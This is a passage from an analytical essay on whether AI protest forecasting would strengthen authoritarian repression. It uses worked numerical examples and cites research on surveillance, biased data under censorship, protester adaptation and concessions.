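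Suppose the group has five members and nobody uses countermeasures. If police have a 20% chance of catching each member, the protest takes place 33% of the time. If a forecast tells police where to look and raises that chance to 40%, the protest takes place 8% of the time. But if the extra checks lead all five to buy countermeasures, the protest is certain to take place. A better forecast could therefore make the protest less likely or more likely. A mass protest is less vulnerable than this group because other people can replace those whom police detain.

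A fourth model, from Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues' *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024), assumes that repression makes security forces easier to mobilise but also makes public support a less informative sign of a ruler's popularity, because people hide their opposition. Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and a popular ruler always sees public support. If an unpopular ruler would see support half of the time, seeing it raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 57%. In a harsher state, where an unpopular ruler would see support 90% of the time, it raises the chance only to 43%.

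In the model, very repressive rulers mobilise whatever the public signal, because mobilising is cheap for them and they don't trust displays of support. Some moderately repressive rulers take the risk of not mobilising when the public appears supportive, and they sometimes lose power, as Nicolae Ceaușescu did in Romania in 1989. Accurate private information about discontent would be most valuable to these rulers because they could use it to decide when to mobilise. The most repressive rulers would save some money, but they are already safe from a surprise.

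### Announced protests and secret plans

Current systems do best on protests that organisers have announced, and police can read announcements without a model. If announcements were as common as in the EMBERS team's sample, organisers would publicly announce an average of 2.3 of the three weekly protests in the invented country. Software could still save work by searching local news and social media in 300 cities every day, but it would give police little information that a diligent officer in each city wouldn't already have.

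If police acted on these announcements, opposition groups would also make fewer of them. In Andirin and colleagues' model, an opposition can announce a protest publicly or plan it secretly, which is harder. If the government would block any protest it expected, the opposition would not announce one. Police would then have to rely on informers and intercepted messages, and a forecasting system built on public announcements would lose its best source.

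Organisers who plan in secret and tell only people they trust will usually attract a smaller crowd than those who can advertise, and some groups will give up because secret planning is too difficult. A government can therefore benefit from watching public announcements even after its forecasts become less accurate.

Sudden cascades of protest are harder to forecast than routine protests and more dangerous to governments. EMBERS missed the start of Brazil's 2013 protests. In Bangladesh in 2024, the killing that transformed the uprising also changed the relationship between repression and protest that a model would have learned from earlier protests. A system could therefore predict weekly marches very well and still fail to protect a government from the protests most likely to overthrow it.

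### Blanket repression

Some governments can repress without knowing who will protest or when. Sun, in *Preventive Indiscriminate Repression*, studies rulers who deliberately repress people without targeting known opponents, to deter mobilisation. Others rely on violence once protests begin. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point to Iran, where cameras meant to enforce the dress code did not keep people off the streets in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

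A better forecast could even lead a government like this to repress less often. Suppose a city has five protests in a year, and the government can always prevent a protest by blocking the streets for that week, at a cost of 1 unit. Without a forecast, the chance of a protest is about 10% in any week. A forecast flags ten weeks, and four of the five protests fall in them. The chance is therefore 40% in a flagged week and about 2% in any other week. The table applies the usual decision rule to two governments.

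| | A protest costs the government 4 units | A protest costs the government 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for blocking | 25% | 7% |
| Without a forecast | Never blocks, 5 protests | Blocks all 52 weeks, no protests |
| With the forecast | Blocks 10 weeks, 1 protest | Blocks 10 weeks, 1 protest |

The forecast makes the more tolerant government more repressive and lets the more fearful one lift its controls for 42 weeks. The increase in repression seems the bigger danger, because it would bring preemptive controls to countries where people can currently protest. The fearful government would lift its controls only if it trusted the forecast, and a government willing to close a city all year may prefer to keep doing so. Both governments would be better off by their own standards, so both have a reason to want the system.

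### Data produced under repression

Repression can degrade the data a forecast needs, a problem Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment censor themselves, so the records used to train a model contain few examples of dissent, and the model can learn less from them as repression increases.

Yang tested how repression affects the accuracy of software that decides which social media posts to censor. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang used ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved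 accuracy significantly.

The experiment is good evidence that censorship software has this weakness, but it didn't test forecasts of protest. The problem may be worse for forecasts, because protests that police prevent never enter the training data. Foreign data would also help less, because Twitter posts can be used to train software to recognize sensitive phrases but don't show when people in a particular Chinese city would have protested.

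Even for censorship, the gain from foreign data is limited. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that political language inside China differs sharply from language on foreign platforms. He cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Yang's result can still hold, because foreign data can improve a model without fully correcting its bias. Law adds that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

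In *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell, Abe Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that officials also manipulate statistics when their careers depend on them, and that machine learning can't solve this political problem. Suppose a local police chief reports only three of ten protests because the central government rewards calm districts. A model trained on those reports will underestimate unrest there, and the government will send reinforcements elsewhere. The next protest in the district may grow larger, giving the chief more reason to hide it. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that officials may also inflate threats when leaders reward vigilance.

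A person who never criticises the government online still travels, makes payments and meets people, and data on these activities are harder to falsify than online posts. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how Chinese transport and payment systems feed surveillance, alongside neighbourhood committees and local police who have long watched residents in person. Such records could show that 200 people from different towns have booked tickets to the same city for the same day. They would be less useful for predicting how many bystanders will join them.

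### How people adapt

Protesters also change their behaviour when they learn what the authorities are looking for. During the 2022 protests against China's Covid restrictions, people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for software to detect. Others use homophones, leave their phones at home or move to private chats. A model trained on earlier protests then relies on signals that people no longer give.

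Authorities can retrain their models, so neither side has a permanent advantage. In a discussion published by the political scientist Rory Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the researcher Jennifer Pan agreed that censorship is a game of cat and mouse. Pan said it was unknown whether language models would make information-gathering more efficient overall, because they also produce much more material for governments to search. Adapting can also hurt protesters, because a coded slogan that censors can't understand may confuse many of the people it is meant to reach.

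Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that even with better AI, governments must choose between punishing innocent people and missing real opponents. Their example is a system that scans a million people for ten real threats. Such systems do flag mostly innocent people, but forecasts of events have a smaller share of false alarms because the events are more common. In the invented country, 1% of cities have a serious protest each week, a thousand times the rate in their example. With the same 20 deployments, the better forecast also misses fewer protests than the weaker one. More than 17 of those deployments still go to quiet cities, but a government loses little by sending officers to a city where nothing happens.

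### Concession instead of repression

*EMBERS at 4 years*, written by the system's developers, suggests that forecasts could instead encourage rulers to negotiate. It argues that governments learn from protests what citizens care about, because taking part requires some sacrifice, and that a forecast could provide the same information without the disruption. It adds that many theories explain why dictatorships collapse instead of negotiating by the lack of credible information about what citizens want. Better information might therefore encourage rulers to accept a transition to democracy, as rulers in Brazil, Uruguay and Chile did without a civil war.

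Chile is a poor example for this argument. According to Dragu and Lupu, Augusto Pinochet expected to win a 1988 referendum on extending his rule, but lost because he underestimated his unpopularity. Accurate information might have led him to cancel the vote. Gehlbach and colleagues also list Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland among the rulers who had to step down after losing a vote. A ruler's ignorance can therefore cause a transition as well as prevent one.

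Concession also depends on what protesters demand. A government that learns that a bus fare increase will bring 100,000 people onto the streets can cancel the increase cheaply. If the same crowd wants the president to resign, the president will probably prefer to send police. Governments can also combine concession with repression. In December 2022, China lifted most of its Covid restrictions after the November protests, but the authorities also detained or pressured some protesters.

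In the model in *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019), rulers who can fully repress political action do so, while rulers with more moderate capacity may allow open opposition even though they could try to prevent it. If better forecasts gave the second group enough capacity to prevent protest altogether, some of them might stop tolerating it.

The details in a forecast affect which response it supports. To make a concession, a government needs to know the reason for a protest and how many people share the grievance. To prevent the protest, police need to know its date, place and organisers. A system that reported only grievances by region would be much less useful for making arrests, though a government that had the underlying data could easily produce the other details.

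### Which improvement would matter most

Better information about where protests will happen would help police most in large countries with too few officers, as in the example with 300 cities. It would mainly help them handle ordinary protests. It would matter less in a police state with officers everywhere, or for an uprising in the capital, where the government already keeps its best forces.

Earlier warning of a new uprising would be more valuable to a government trying to survive. The government could send police before the first crowd grew, or remove the grievance. But existing models are worst at predicting onsets, and accuracy usually declines as lead time increases, as it did for Bolivia's roadblocks. Extra lead time also adds little once police have enough time to travel. If moving officers takes two days, a five-day warning is hardly more useful for deployment than a three-day one.

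Identifying organisers would probably strengthen preemptive repression the most, because police can act on a name without knowing the date of a protest. In Kuran's theory of hidden opposition, arresting the one person willing to protest alone could stop an uprising that thousands would have joined. In China, Xu and, separately, Beraja and colleagues found effects of surveillance that came from tools for tracking and recognising people.

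Even with better forecasts, police would still have to decide whom to target. *Whom to Repress* (De Jaegher 2025) models a government that can spread a fixed repression budget across dissidents who differ in ability and motivation. The best choice depends on how much the dissidents need one another. If they can easily replace each other, the government should reduce the strongest to the level of the rest. If they are moderately dependent on one another, it should concentrate on the most able. If every dissident is essential, it should target the least motivated, who are easiest to discourage. A list of leaders would therefore be most useful in the middle case, and police who target leaders in a movement with many capable replacements may achieve little.

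Governments can sometimes identify likely protesters without a statistical forecast. During a 2022 banking crisis in China's Henan province, depositors who had lost access to their money wanted to travel to protest. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials reportedly kept them from travelling by turning their Covid health codes red. The officials needed only a list of the banks' customers and control over the codes.

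Even when police already have a list of organisers, a forecast of the protest's date would let them hold people for less time. Suppose police know 50 organisers and expect one protest in the coming year. Without a date, they would have to detain all 50 for the year, a total of 18,250 days of detention. If a forecast correctly identified the week of the protest, they could hold each organiser for seven days, a total of 350 days. Short detentions are cheaper, attract less attention abroad and are easier to repeat, so a government that already knows its opponents could use a good forecast to repress them more often.
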